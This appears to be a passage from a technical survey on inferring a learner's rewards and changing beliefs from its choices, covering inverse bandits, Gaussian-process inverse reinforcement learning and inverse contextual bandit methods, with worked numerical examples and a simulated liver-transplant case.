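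Inverting the formula becomes unreliable when the learner is nearly sure of its choice. If the observer mistakes a probability of 0.40 for 0.41, $v^{-1}$ changes by 0.03, but if it mistakes 0.01 for 0.02, $v^{-1}$ changes by 0.27. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner pulls an arm other than its overall favourite and both arms have at least some minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds, and these run out as the learner converges. In their tests with Thompson sampling and two similar algorithms, they set the minimum at 0.4, which restricts the observer to rounds in which the learner is almost evenly split between two arms.

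The main measure of error adds up the errors in the usable rounds but divides by the total number of rounds, so it falls when usable rounds become rare. In the tests, it kept falling after the average error within the usable rounds had levelled off. This continued fall was due more to the learner settling on one arm than to any improvement in the observer's estimates.

The observer also needs to know the choice probabilities, which a single pull doesn't reveal. One solution is to study learners that update their beliefs only after a batch of pulls, so that each arm's share of the pulls in a batch estimates the probability of choosing it. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, Petriconi and colleagues' bound guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that every share is within 9.4 percentage points of the true probability for batches of 500 and within 4.3 points for batches of 2,000. However, larger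 batches make the learner slower to respond to what it finds.

Knowing the exact algorithm matters less here than for Guo and colleagues' estimators, because Petriconi and colleagues prove that the error stays limited if the learner is close to the reference. The error may still not be small. For a true Thompson sampler with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.33 that chooses A 80 per cent of the time, the believed gap is 0.33, but the inversion above gives 0.45. If the learner's beliefs also depend on the situation in which it chooses, the inference requires other tools, such as Hüyük and colleagues' inverse contextual bandits.

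### Observers who can intervene

All these limits apply to an observer who only watches. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the observer can also pay the learner for choosing particular actions. If A is worth 0.7 to the learner and B is worth 0.4, a payment of 0.3 for B makes them equal. A learner who always chooses A will have regret once the payment exceeds 0.3, so the learner from the impossibility proof can no longer hide its preferences.

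Zhang and colleagues have the observer adjust the payments with a no-regret algorithm that tries to minimise the learner's total reward. The two algorithms settle where the payments cancel out the differences between the actions, so the average payment reveals the learner's rewards up to a constant. Simply raising the payment for B until the learner switches fails, because a no-regret learner's choices depend on past payments. A learner that has earned a lot from B may go on choosing it long after the payment has dropped, so the point at which it switches is a poor measure of the difference in reward. Zhang and colleagues' method works for any no-regret algorithm, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. But it requires the learner to have low regret even when the payments keep changing, which is a stronger assumption than low regret with fixed rewards.

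An observer may also intervene to help the learner. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a person suggests an arm, a robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. If the person uses win-stay-lose-shift, the robot can infer every reward from the suggestions and play as well as the best bandit algorithm. How clearly the person's choices revealed the rewards mattered more than how well the person played. In simulations with 50 rounds, the robot and a win-stay-lose-shift person had an average regret of 3.5, against 3.2 for the best learner playing alone.

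The robot can also do harm. If it always pulls the arm that the person has suggested most often, one unlucky early result can make both of them abandon the best arm permanently. A robot trained to help someone who usually picks the arm with the best average so far raised that person's total reward by 2.13. A robot trained to treat the person as a noisy expert lowered it by 3.95, and one trained to help a Thompson sampler lowered it by 2.18. As with Giles and Chan's simulated learners, assuming some form of learning was generally better than assuming none, but here assuming the wrong form could leave the person worse off than having no help.

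Helping someone may not require inferring their reward. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) study two agents who share an objective that only one of them knows. They prove that their algorithm leads both agents to optimal policies through repeated interaction, even though the helper never sees the objective or its values and doesn't try to reconstruct it.

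## Gaussian processes as priors over rewards and over time

The bandit results treat the arms as unrelated, so an observer learns about an arm only when the learner pulls it. In most problems, however, rewards are related across options and over time. A driver who dislikes one steep street probably dislikes other steep streets, and what she wants this week is probably close to what she wanted last week. A Gaussian process prior can express both kinds of relation.

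Such a prior is especially useful when the reward changes, because IRL is then ambiguous at every time step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* points out. With 10 states, a policy leaves 10 numbers undetermined if the reward is fixed, and 520 if the reward can differ in each week of a year.

### From two numbers to a function

Suppose an observer models the rewards of two streets as jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The streets are alike, so the observer gives their rewards a correlation of 0.9. If it then learns that the first street's reward is 2, its expected reward for the second rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the correlation were 0, it would learn nothing about the second street.

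A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, which may be states, times or combinations of the two. Most authors set the prior mean to zero, so the kernel encodes nearly all the prior's assumptions.

Suppose the observer has noisy readings $y$ of the function at $n$ points, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Its estimate at a new point $x_*$ is

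$$\hat f(x_*) = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is the table of covariances between the $n$ points and $k_*$ lists their covariances with the new one. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings. Its variance is $k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$, which is small near the readings and returns to the prior variance far away from them.

### Similar states, similar rewards

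A reward that adds up features with fixed weights can't express a wish to drive fast except near the police. Suppose speeding adds 1 and a nearby police car subtracts 2. The driver then minds the police just as much when she is driving slowly, and she still gains 1 by speeding past them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features by giving it a Gaussian process prior with the kernel

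$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k \lambda_k (x_k-x'_k)^2\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the feature values of two states, $\alpha^2$ is the overall variance, and $\lambda_k$ measures the relevance of feature $k$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 for the distance to the nearest police car and 0.01 for the distance to the nearest motorcycle. If two states differ only in the police distance, by 2, their rewards have a correlation of 0.14 and can be quite different. If they differ by 2 only in the motorcycle distance, the correlation is 0.98. The method learns both the relevances and the rewards from the demonstrations.

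Since the observer has no readings of the reward, Levine and colleagues link the reward to the choices through the demonstrator that Cao and colleagues also study, whose objective includes a bonus for random choice. With $\beta = 1$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid r) = \sum_i \big(Q(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i)\big), \qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

They look for the rewards $u$ and kernel parameters that maximise this plus the log-probability of $u$ under the Gaussian process, which apart from a constant is

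$$-\tfrac12 u^{\top}K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\ln|K|.$$

Suppose two states differ only in one feature. Their rewards might have a correlation of 0.9 if the feature has low relevance, and 0 if it has high relevance. With a variance of 1 and the constant term left out, the log density of rewards (1, 1) is 0.30 under the correlated kernel and −1 under the uncorrelated one. For rewards (1, −1), the values are −9.2 and −1. Equal rewards therefore favour a low relevance for the feature, and opposite rewards strongly favour a high one.

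Each optimisation step inverts $K$, which takes time that grows as the cube of the number of points. Levine and colleagues therefore optimise the reward at a smaller set of states, called inducing points, and give every other state the mean that the Gaussian process predicts from them, ignoring the uncertainty in that prediction. The inducing points are all the states in the demonstrations, plus random ones up to a chosen number. With 128 inducing points instead of 1,024, the inversion is about 500 times faster. Two well-placed points would be enough for a true reward with two constant regions.

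Levine and colleagues tested their method, GPIRL, on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. States within 3 cells of one colour had a negative reward, or a positive one if they were also within 2 cells of a second colour. Moves went in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. The observer saw paths of eight steps and knew the distance from each state to the nearest object of each type. With 16 or more paths, the policy computed from GPIRL's reward consistently did as well as the policy for the true reward. Sixteen paths contain only 128 choices, one for every eight states. GPIRL still did well with 32 paths and 12 colours, when only 2 of the 24 distances mattered. A linear method did worse, and so did one that builds its own features but assumes an optimal demonstrator.

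GPIRL was also tested in a driving simulator, in which the rule was to go as fast as possible but not to exceed twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of the police. When the features were discrete, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the highway where the demonstrations were recorded, but much better on new highways. This suggests that the other methods found rewards that worked on one highway without identifying the rule. GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones.

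The tests favoured GPIRL in some ways. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks hard for linear methods, and they expect a linear method to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known. The synthetic demonstrations came from the same behavioural model that the observer assumed, and the human drivers followed a set rule rather than their own preferences.

### Earlier and deeper versions

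*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) begins with a simpler formulation, in which the demonstrator always acts optimally and the observer sees its whole policy. Each action then implies that certain sums of rewards are at least as large as others. With a Gaussian prior, finding the most probable reward that satisfies these inequalities is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. However, a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities if they allow ties, and it is the most probable reward when the prior mean is zero. The observer therefore needs a more informative prior mean or has to require that the optimal actions be strictly better than the alternatives.

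Qiao and Beling infer rewards from incomplete and noisy observations by using a separate Gaussian process for the reward of each action and treating each choice as a preference for the chosen action over the others. In grid tests, apprentices trained on this reward reached the teacher's goal more often than those trained on the reward from Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few demonstrations. In another test, where an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley, the observer saw actions in only half of the states and predicted the rewards of the rest. A policy trained on these rewards did about as well as the teacher.

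A kernel that compares features directly can fail when similar features don't imply similar rewards. In one grid, every cell is red or blue, and a state is worth 1 if exactly four of the nine cells in its three-by-three neighbourhood are blue, −1 if five are blue, and 0 otherwise. Changing the colour of one cell can reverse the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds a layer of Gaussian processes that turns the original features into new ones, and another Gaussian process predicts the reward from these. After the model was trained on 128 demonstrations, states with the same reward clustered in the new feature space. Ordinary GPIRL did well on the grid it was trained on, but the deep version was much better on new grids. With $K$ inducing points and $n$ states, the deep version's computation grows as $nK^2$ instead of $n^3$.

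### Nearby times, similar rewards

All these methods assume that the demonstrator's reward stays fixed. If it changes, the observer can instead use a Gaussian process to model each reward weight as a function of time, $w_t$.

Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019), in *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, used Gaussian processes over time to model the changing skills of players and teams. In one version, a competitor whose skill score is $d$ higher than the opponent's wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. This is also the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ for choosing between two options whose rewards differ by $d$. Their method can therefore infer changing preferences from choices, provided the choices don't affect what happens later. They discuss several kernels, which make different assumptions about how a skill, or here a reward weight, changes over time.

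| Kernel | Covariance of $w_i$ and $w_j$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $c$ | The weight never changes |
| Wiener | $q\min(i,j)$ | Each step is independent of earlier ones, with variance $q$ |
| Squared exponential | $\alpha^2 e^{-(i-j)^2/2\ell^2}$ | The weight changes smoothly and stays around a fixed mean |
| Matérn 1/2 | $\alpha^2 e^{-\lvert i-j\rvert/\ell}$ | The weight changes jaggedly and stays around a fixed mean |
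| Change-point | $\alpha^2$ within a regime, 0 between regimes | The weight is constant within a regime and unrelated across regimes |

The Wiener kernel describes a random walk. The covariance of $w_i$ and $w_j$ is $\min(i,j)$ times the step variance because the two weights share only their first $\min(i,j)$ steps. For example, $w_3$ and $w_5$ share the first three. The variance of the weight grows without limit, and the best forecast for next week is this week's estimate. Hüyük and colleagues use this kernel in an algorithm that assumes only that a clinician's beliefs change smoothly.

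The Wiener process in the table starts at zero, which can create a false trend. For example, if the weekly estimates of a weight are 5, 5 and 5, and the noise variance and step variance are both 0.1, the posterior means are 3.1, 4.2 and 4.6, so the weight appears to rise. Adding a constant kernel with a large variance lets the process start anywhere, and the posterior means are then all close to 5.

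The lengthscale $\ell$ in the squared exponential kernel determines how quickly the reward can change. With a lengthscale of four weeks, the correlation is 0.97 between consecutive weeks, 0.61 over four weeks and 0.01 over twelve. Forecasts return to the prior mean over a similar period. This return is reasonable for a passing mood, but not for a man who gradually comes to prefer quiet streets and never changes back.

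The change-point kernel requires the observer to know or estimate when each regime begins. It also assumes that each new regime is unrelated to earlier ones, so an observer of a taxi driver would have to infer again, at the end of every shift, that she wants to go home.

Observers can build other kernels by adding or multiplying these. For example, the sum of a slow and a fast squared exponential kernel describes a taste that changes over years and also varies from week to week. Maystre and colleagues found that different sports needed different kernels, so there is little reason to expect one kernel to suit every demonstrator.

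### How smoothing blurs a switch

Suppose a demonstrator suddenly acquires a preference in the third week, and the observer's separate weekly estimates of one reward weight are 0, 0 and 1. The noise variance is 0.1, about what 40 choices a week would give for a demonstrator close to indifferent between two options. The observer uses a Wiener kernel with a step variance of 0.1. The covariance table is

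$$K = 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&2&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the posterior means are $K(K+0.1I)^{-1}y$. Multiplying out is equivalent to solving

$$3w_1-w_2=0,\qquad -w_1+3w_2-w_3=0,\qquad -w_2+2w_3=1.$$

The first two equations give $w_2 = 3w_1$ and $w_3 = 8w_1$, and the last then gives $w_1 = 1/13$. The posterior means are therefore 1/13, 3/13 and 8/13, or 0.08, 0.23 and 0.62.

The observer's estimates rise gradually instead of switching. The estimate for the second week has gone up because of choices the demonstrator made in the third. If a hospital had issued a new guideline at the start of the third week, its doctors would seem to have begun changing their behaviour before then. An observer who estimated each week using only the data up to the end of that week would get 0 for the second week, but still 0.62 for the third.

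With a larger step variance, the observer expects bigger changes and smooths less.

| Step variance | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Standard deviation in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

With a step variance of 1, the switch is clearly visible in the estimates, but they are barely more precise than the separate weekly ones, whose standard deviation is 0.32. A chance run of unusual choices in the third week would also look like a switch. A change-point kernel with a variance of 1 and a boundary before the third week gives estimates of 0, 0 and 0.91, and still pools the data within each regime.

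### Combining time with features

Several weights may change together. Suppose a driver's weights for speed and quiet tend to move in opposite directions, and the table $\Sigma_B$ gives the covariances of their weekly steps:

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.05\\-0.05&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Hüyük and colleagues combine a table like this with the table of covariances over time, $\Sigma_T$, using a Kronecker product. This replaces each entry of $\Sigma_T$ with that entry times the whole of $\Sigma_B$. For two weeks with the Wiener kernel,

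$$\Sigma_T\otimes\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_B&\Sigma_B\\\Sigma_B&2\Sigma_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance between the weight for speed in week 2 and the weight for quiet in week 3 is therefore 2 × (−0.05) = −0.1. If the observer learns that the weight for speed has risen by 1, it expects the weight for quiet to have fallen by 0.5, even without direct evidence about quiet. Using the Kronecker product means assuming that all the weights follow the same kind of process over time. With a squared exponential kernel, for instance, they all have the same lengthscale.

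The same idea works for rewards that are nonlinear in the features if we multiply a kernel over states by a kernel over time. If two states have a correlation of 0.9 and two weeks a correlation of 0.8, the reward of one state in one week has a correlation of 0.72 with the reward of the other state in the other week. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (Ingram, 2019) combines the date of a tennis match with its playing surface in this way, so that a recent match on clay counts most towards predicting another match on clay. The model predicted results in the 2018 season of the men's tour better than the standard Elo and Glicko ratings, particularly when it included the surface.

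### Fitting the process to choices

The posterior formulas are exact when the data are the function's values plus Gaussian noise. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) presents Gaussian-process IRL in this form. But an observer of behaviour sees only choices, and the Boltzmann likelihood of a choice isn't Gaussian, so the observer has to approximate the posterior.

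The Laplace approximation finds the most probable reward and fits a Gaussian whose width matches the curvature of the log-posterior there. Suppose a demonstrator picks A over B in 9 of 10 choices, $\beta$ is 1, and the prior for the reward gap $g$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The log-posterior peaks where

$$9-\frac{10}{1+e^{-g}}-g=0,$$

which gives $g = 1.24$. The choices alone would give 2.20, and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The curvature is 2.74, so the variance is 1/2.74 = 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.60. In Ingram's model the posterior has a single peak, so this approach is fast and reliable. In IRL there may be several peaks, and the Laplace approximation describes only one of them.

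Variational methods adjust a Gaussian until it is close to the whole posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) does this for the $Q$-values rather than the rewards, using a Gaussian process when the states are continuous. The rewards then follow from the $Q$-values in one step. The method models the covariances between $Q$-values because choices depend only on the differences between them. If two $Q$-values each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the observer can be confident about which action is better while remaining uncertain about both values.

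To compute the likelihood, they average the Boltzmann rule over the uncertain $Q$-values. For two actions, their approximation gives

$$P(A)\approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta m/\sqrt{1+3\beta^2 v/\pi^2}\big)},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the difference. If $m$ is 2.20 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of choosing A is 90 per cent when the observer is certain of the difference, but 81 per cent when $v$ is 4.

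Sampling is slower, but with enough samples it can represent a posterior of any shape. Bajgar and colleagues used it as a reference on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. Ideally, 90 per cent of the true rewards would lie within the 90 per cent credible intervals. The proportion was 89 per cent for sampling, 90 per cent for their variational method and 52 per cent for Chan and van der Schaar's method. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of the last method to its use of a single estimate of the $Q$-values. Their variational method also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image. Its scores were close to those of a leading method that doesn't estimate uncertainty, at 19.7 against 20.0 in Pong and 701 against 740 in Space Invaders. They had no reference posterior for the games, so the evidence that the intervals are accurate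 comes only from the small grids.

Whichever approximation the observer uses, exact calculations with a general kernel take time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the length of the record makes them eight times slower. A reward over 1,024 states and 200 weeks has 204,800 values, and their covariance table has about 42 billion entries. The Kronecker structure helps because the observer can invert the two smaller tables separately, but the likelihood of the choices usually breaks that structure. Ingram fits his model to thousands of matches in seconds by using the fact that each match involves only two players. Maystre and colleagues replace each result with equivalent Gaussian readings and repeatedly improve them. Each round takes time proportional to the number of results, so they can analyse millions.

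### Setting the kernel

The kernel's parameters determine how much the observer smooths, and the usual way to set them is to maximise the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the data averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. For Gaussian readings its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12 y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\ln|K+\sigma^2I|-\tfrac n2\ln 2\pi.$$

The first term favours kernels that fit the data, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost any data. For the estimates 0, 0 and 1, step variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 score −3.52, −2.51 and −3.40. The middle value is best, but it makes the data only 2.4 times as probable as a step variance of 1 does. The change-point kernel scores only slightly higher, at −2.48, even though the observer chose its boundary after seeing the data. Three weeks of data are therefore not enough to distinguish a drift from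 a switch.

A longer record may still give a misleading step variance if the kernel is the wrong kind. Suppose a weight, observed exactly, stays constant over 50 weekly steps except for one jump of 1. The best-fitting Wiener step variance is the average squared step, 1/50 = 0.02. This implies a typical change of 0.14 every week, although the weight changes only once, and makes the jump a seven-standard-deviation event.

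The observer can detect a bad kernel setting by predicting each week's estimate from the weeks before it. With the right kernel, about a third of the new estimates should fall more than one standard deviation from the prediction, and about one in twenty more than two. In the three-week example, the last estimate is 2.8 standard deviations from its prediction with a step variance of 0.01, 2.0 with 0.1 and 0.9 with 1. If large misses are common, or several in a row have the same sign, the observer is smoothing too much. If nearly every estimate falls well within one standard deviation, the kernel allows for more change than there is. A squared exponential lengthscale that is too short has a similar effect, because it makes the weeks almost independent.

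When a Gaussian process describes rewards across states, Levine and colleagues found that the objective can also rise to infinity as the kernel variance or all the relevances shrink towards zero, provided the rewards shrink as well. The learned reward is then flat and explains none of the demonstrator's behaviour. They prevent this by penalising kernels that make inducing points almost perfectly correlated, and they add a second penalty to favour using few features. The objective may also have several peaks, so they run the optimisation from several random starting points. If runs with similar scores give different relevances, the demonstrations don't determine which features matter to the demonstrator.

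## Inferring what a learner believed at each decision

A Gaussian process can track reward weights as they change, but it doesn't model why they change. If the demonstrator is a learner, its behaviour changes because it acts on a belief about its reward and revises that belief after seeing what happens. Hüyük and colleagues use this model of learning to infer the learner's true reward weights $w$ and its beliefs over time, $b_1$ to $b_T$. They call the problem inverse contextual bandits.

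In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of each option, called its context, before it chooses. In the main example, liver transplantation, clinicians choose a patient from the waiting list when a donor liver arrives. Each pairing of liver and patient has features, such as the patient's age and whether the blood types match. The observer has a record of the features and the choices, but not of how good each result seemed to the clinicians or what they believed when they chose. In the model, a choice does not affect which options come up next, so the learner only has to consider the immediate reward.

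Jacq et al. and Ramponi et al. infer only the true reward, but an auditor who asks why a patient was passed over in 1999 needs to know what clinicians believed about the reward then. These beliefs are harder to infer than beliefs about a hidden fact, such as whether a patient has an infection. An observer who has seen the same test results as the doctor can recompute the doctor's estimate of that fact, but a belief about the reward depends on the rewards the learner has received, which the observer never sees.

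### A learner that follows Bayes' rule

Hüyük and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first, B-ICB, assumes that the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let $x_t(a)$ be the features of option $a$ at step $t$. The reward for choosing $a$ is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot x_t(a)$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The learner doesn't know $w$, and its belief $b_t$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. To make a choice, it draws a set of weights $\tilde w_t$ from this belief and applies the Boltzmann rule to the values $\tilde w_t\cdot x_t(a)$. It then receives a reward $r_t$ and updates its belief. With $x$ standing for the features of the option it chose,

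$$\Sigma_{t+1}=\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}xx^{\top}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\Sigma_{t+1}\Big(\Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}r_t\,x\Big).$$

Suppose there is one feature, the learner's initial belief has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The learner chooses an option whose feature value is 1 and receives a reward of 2. The new variance is $1/(1+1)=0.5$ and the new mean is $0.5\times(0+2)=1$, halfway between the reward it expected and the reward it received. If it chooses another option with feature value 1 and again receives a reward of 2, the variance falls to 0.33 and the mean rises only to 1.33.

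Because the learner draws its weights at random, its choices depend on how certain it is. Suppose a learner with $\beta=5$ and a believed weight of 1 chooses between options with feature values of 1 and 0. If it is certain of the weight, it picks the first option 99 per cent of the time. If its belief has a variance of 0.5, it does so only about 90 per cent of the time, and an observer who ignored the uncertainty would infer a believed weight of 0.44 instead of 1.

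The variances do not depend on the rewards, so an observer who knows the learner's initial belief can compute them from the recorded choices. If the observer also knew every reward, it could compute the means, which do depend on the rewards, and so reconstruct the whole belief trajectory.

### Filling in the unseen rewards

B-ICB estimates the rewards with a version of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and improving the parameters that govern them. The hidden quantities are the rewards $r_t$ and the weights $\tilde w_t$ that the learner drew, and the parameters are the true weights $w$ and the initial belief $b_1$. The observer starts with a guess at $w$ and $b_1$, then samples the hidden quantities many times.

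In each round, the observer first samples the rewards. A plausible reward has to fit the current guess at $w$ and lead to beliefs from which the learner could have drawn its later weights. In the example above, suppose the observer's guess at $w$ is 1, so it would expect a first reward of about 1, with a variance of 1. Suppose also that in its current sample, the learner drew a weight of 1.5 at the second step. The mean of the learner's second belief is half the first reward, so a draw of 1.5 fits best with a reward of 3. The observer combines both pieces of evidence and samples the reward from a normal distribution with mean 1.67 and variance 0.67. In a longer record, the weights drawn at all later steps count as evidence about the first reward.

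Next the observer samples the weights. Their distribution has no simple formula, because the Boltzmann probability of a choice isn't Gaussian, so B-ICB uses a single step of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The observer draws proposed weights from the learner's belief at that time step and calculates the probability of the recorded choice under both the proposed and the current weights. If the choice is more probable under the proposed weights, the observer accepts them. Otherwise it accepts them with a probability equal to the proposed weights' probability of the choice divided by the current weights'. For example, suppose that $\beta=1$ and the learner chose the option with feature value 1 from the same two options. This choice has a probability of 62 per cent under the current weight of 0.5 and 27 per cent under a proposed weight of −1, so the observer accepts the proposal with probability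 0.27/0.62, or 43 per cent.

After many rounds of sampling, the observer moves its guesses at $w$ and $b_1$ a little in the direction that makes the samples more probable, taking its own prior into account. For $w$, this is a gradual regression that predicts the sampled rewards from the features of the chosen options. If the sampled rewards in the example average 1.67 for a feature value of 1, the guess at $w$ rises from 1 towards 1.67. The observer then samples again, because the new guess at $w$ implies different rewards. Hüyük and colleagues kept 1,000 samples per cycle and ran 100 cycles.

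The evidence about $w$ thus comes from the direction in which the choices shift. If clinicians gave livers to younger patients more and more often, B-ICB would infer that the rewards for doing so were better than expected, and therefore that the true weight favours younger patients.

This explanation works only if the learner changes at a pace consistent with Bayes' rule. After the initial belief and 99 rewards, each with a variance of 1, one more reward moves the mean by only 1/101 of the difference between that reward and the expected one. To change its believed weight by 1 in a single step, the learner would need a reward about 100 standard deviations from what it expected. A hospital can change its practice that fast by issuing a guideline. B-ICB would have to model the change as spread over many decisions or as the result of chance.

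### Replacing the update rule with smoothness

The second algorithm, NB-ICB, drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. The belief $b_t$ is a list of average weights, one for each feature, and follows the Wiener process described in the previous section, with steps of covariance $\Sigma_B$. The learner still draws the weights for each choice from around its current belief, but with a constant covariance $\Sigma_P$, so it doesn't become more certain with experience.

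The observer again alternates between sampling the drawn weights and sampling the beliefs. It samples the weights with the same Metropolis–Hastings step as before. Given those weights, the beliefs have a Gaussian distribution, which it computes with the formula used to smooth the weekly estimates in the earlier example. The observer has no rewards to fill in and no $w$ to improve, so it collects the sampled belief trajectories.

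Hüyük and colleagues are only partly right that their second approach, NB-ICB, can relax the assumption of linear, normally distributed rewards. NB-ICB never models the rewards the learner received, so their noise can have any distribution. But the Metropolis–Hastings step has to calculate how probable a choice is under a given set of weights, which requires a formula for turning weights and features into values. They use the same linear formula in NB-ICB as in B-ICB. They say elsewhere that an observer could substitute any nonlinear function, but the observer would still have to choose one. If clinicians favour the middle-aged over both the young and the old, linear weights on age cannot express this, however they change over time.

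NB-ICB also doesn't estimate the true reward. Using the last belief in the trajectory as an estimate assumes that learning was nearly complete and that the learner forgot nothing. This fails for one of the simulated learners described below, which moves steadily from equal weights to the true ones, then all the way back. Its last belief is the same as its first, and its best estimate of the true reward is in the middle of the record. B-ICB does estimate $w$, and a hospital could use the estimate to write a guideline that improves on past practice, but only if clinicians learned roughly as B-ICB assumes.

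### Tests on simulated clinicians

To measure accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues needed demonstrators whose beliefs they knew. They took the features of real livers and patients and simulated the choices, with 500 donor livers and three candidates for each. There were seven demonstrators:

- Stationary: knows the true weights from the start.
- Sampling: learns by Bayes' rule and draws weights from its belief, as B-ICB assumes.
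- Optimistic: learns by Bayes' rule but favours options it is unsure about.
- Greedy: learns by Bayes' rule and acts on the mean of its belief.
- Stepping: gives all features equal weight until halfway, then switches to the true weights.
- Linear: moves steadily from equal weights to the true ones over the whole record.
- Regressing: reaches the true weights halfway, then returns to equal weights.

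The rival methods all adapt Bayesian IRL. One fits a fixed reward to the whole record. Others fit a separate reward to each of 5 or 10 equal windows, or to each decision. Two more use change-point IRL to choose the boundaries of 5 or 10 segments. As a baseline, an observer could ignore the choices and guess that all features have equal weight.

One set of results measures how closely each method reproduced the demonstrator's choice probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones. For example, if the demonstrator chooses one of two options 73 per cent of the time, predicting 63 per cent gives an error of about 0.02, and predicting 30 per cent gives about 0.4.

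| Method | Stationary | Sampling | Optimistic | Greedy | Stepping | Linear | Regressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.556 |
| One fixed reward | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 5 windows | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 10 windows | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
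| 5 segments, boundaries fitted | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 10 segments, boundaries fitted | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Every decision separately | 0.417 | 0.354 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| B-ICB | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| NB-ICB | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

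Fitting each decision separately gave by far the worst results, because one choice among three patients provides very little information about eight weights. Dividing the record into ten parts and fitting each one separately was also usually worse than assuming that nothing changed. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that each part has too little data and that separate fits ignore the similarity between neighbouring parts.

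More surprisingly, a single fixed reward did well. It came within 0.001 of the best method for the Sampling learner and within 0.002 for the Regressing one. It also beat NB-ICB for four of the seven demonstrators. It did clearly worse than NB-ICB only for the Stepping learner, where its error was more than twice NB-ICB's.

For the Sampling learner, the reason may be that it had little left to learn after the early decisions. The simulated rewards had a noise standard deviation of 0.10, so a learner could estimate a feature's weight to within about 0.02 after 25 informative decisions. It would then behave almost like a stationary demonstrator for most of the 500 decisions. A noisier reward would slow the learning and should give methods that model learning a larger advantage.

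B-ICB's lead over the fixed reward for the Stationary demonstrator needs a different explanation, since the fixed-reward method's assumption is correct there. The lead may be noise, because the fixed-reward result varied by about 0.02 between runs, twice the size of the lead. The fitting may also have gone wrong. In an early version of the tests, with only two features, Bayesian IRL's average error in the Stationary demonstrator's weights was 0.181, compared with 0.183 for guessing equal weights. A correct model that does no better than a guess that ignores the data has probably not been fitted properly, so some of the gains over Bayesian IRL may come from the sampler rather than from the treatment of learning.

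Choice probabilities are also a weak test of whether the observer has recovered the learner's beliefs, because two sets of weights can predict similar choices if they differ mainly in features that seldom vary between candidates. Hüyük and colleagues therefore also measured belief error, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the record. In the two-feature tests, a fixed reward's error for the Sampling learner was largest in the early steps, when the learner was changing fastest, while the errors of B-ICB and NB-ICB were spread more evenly. This matters to historians because they are most interested in the years of rapid change.

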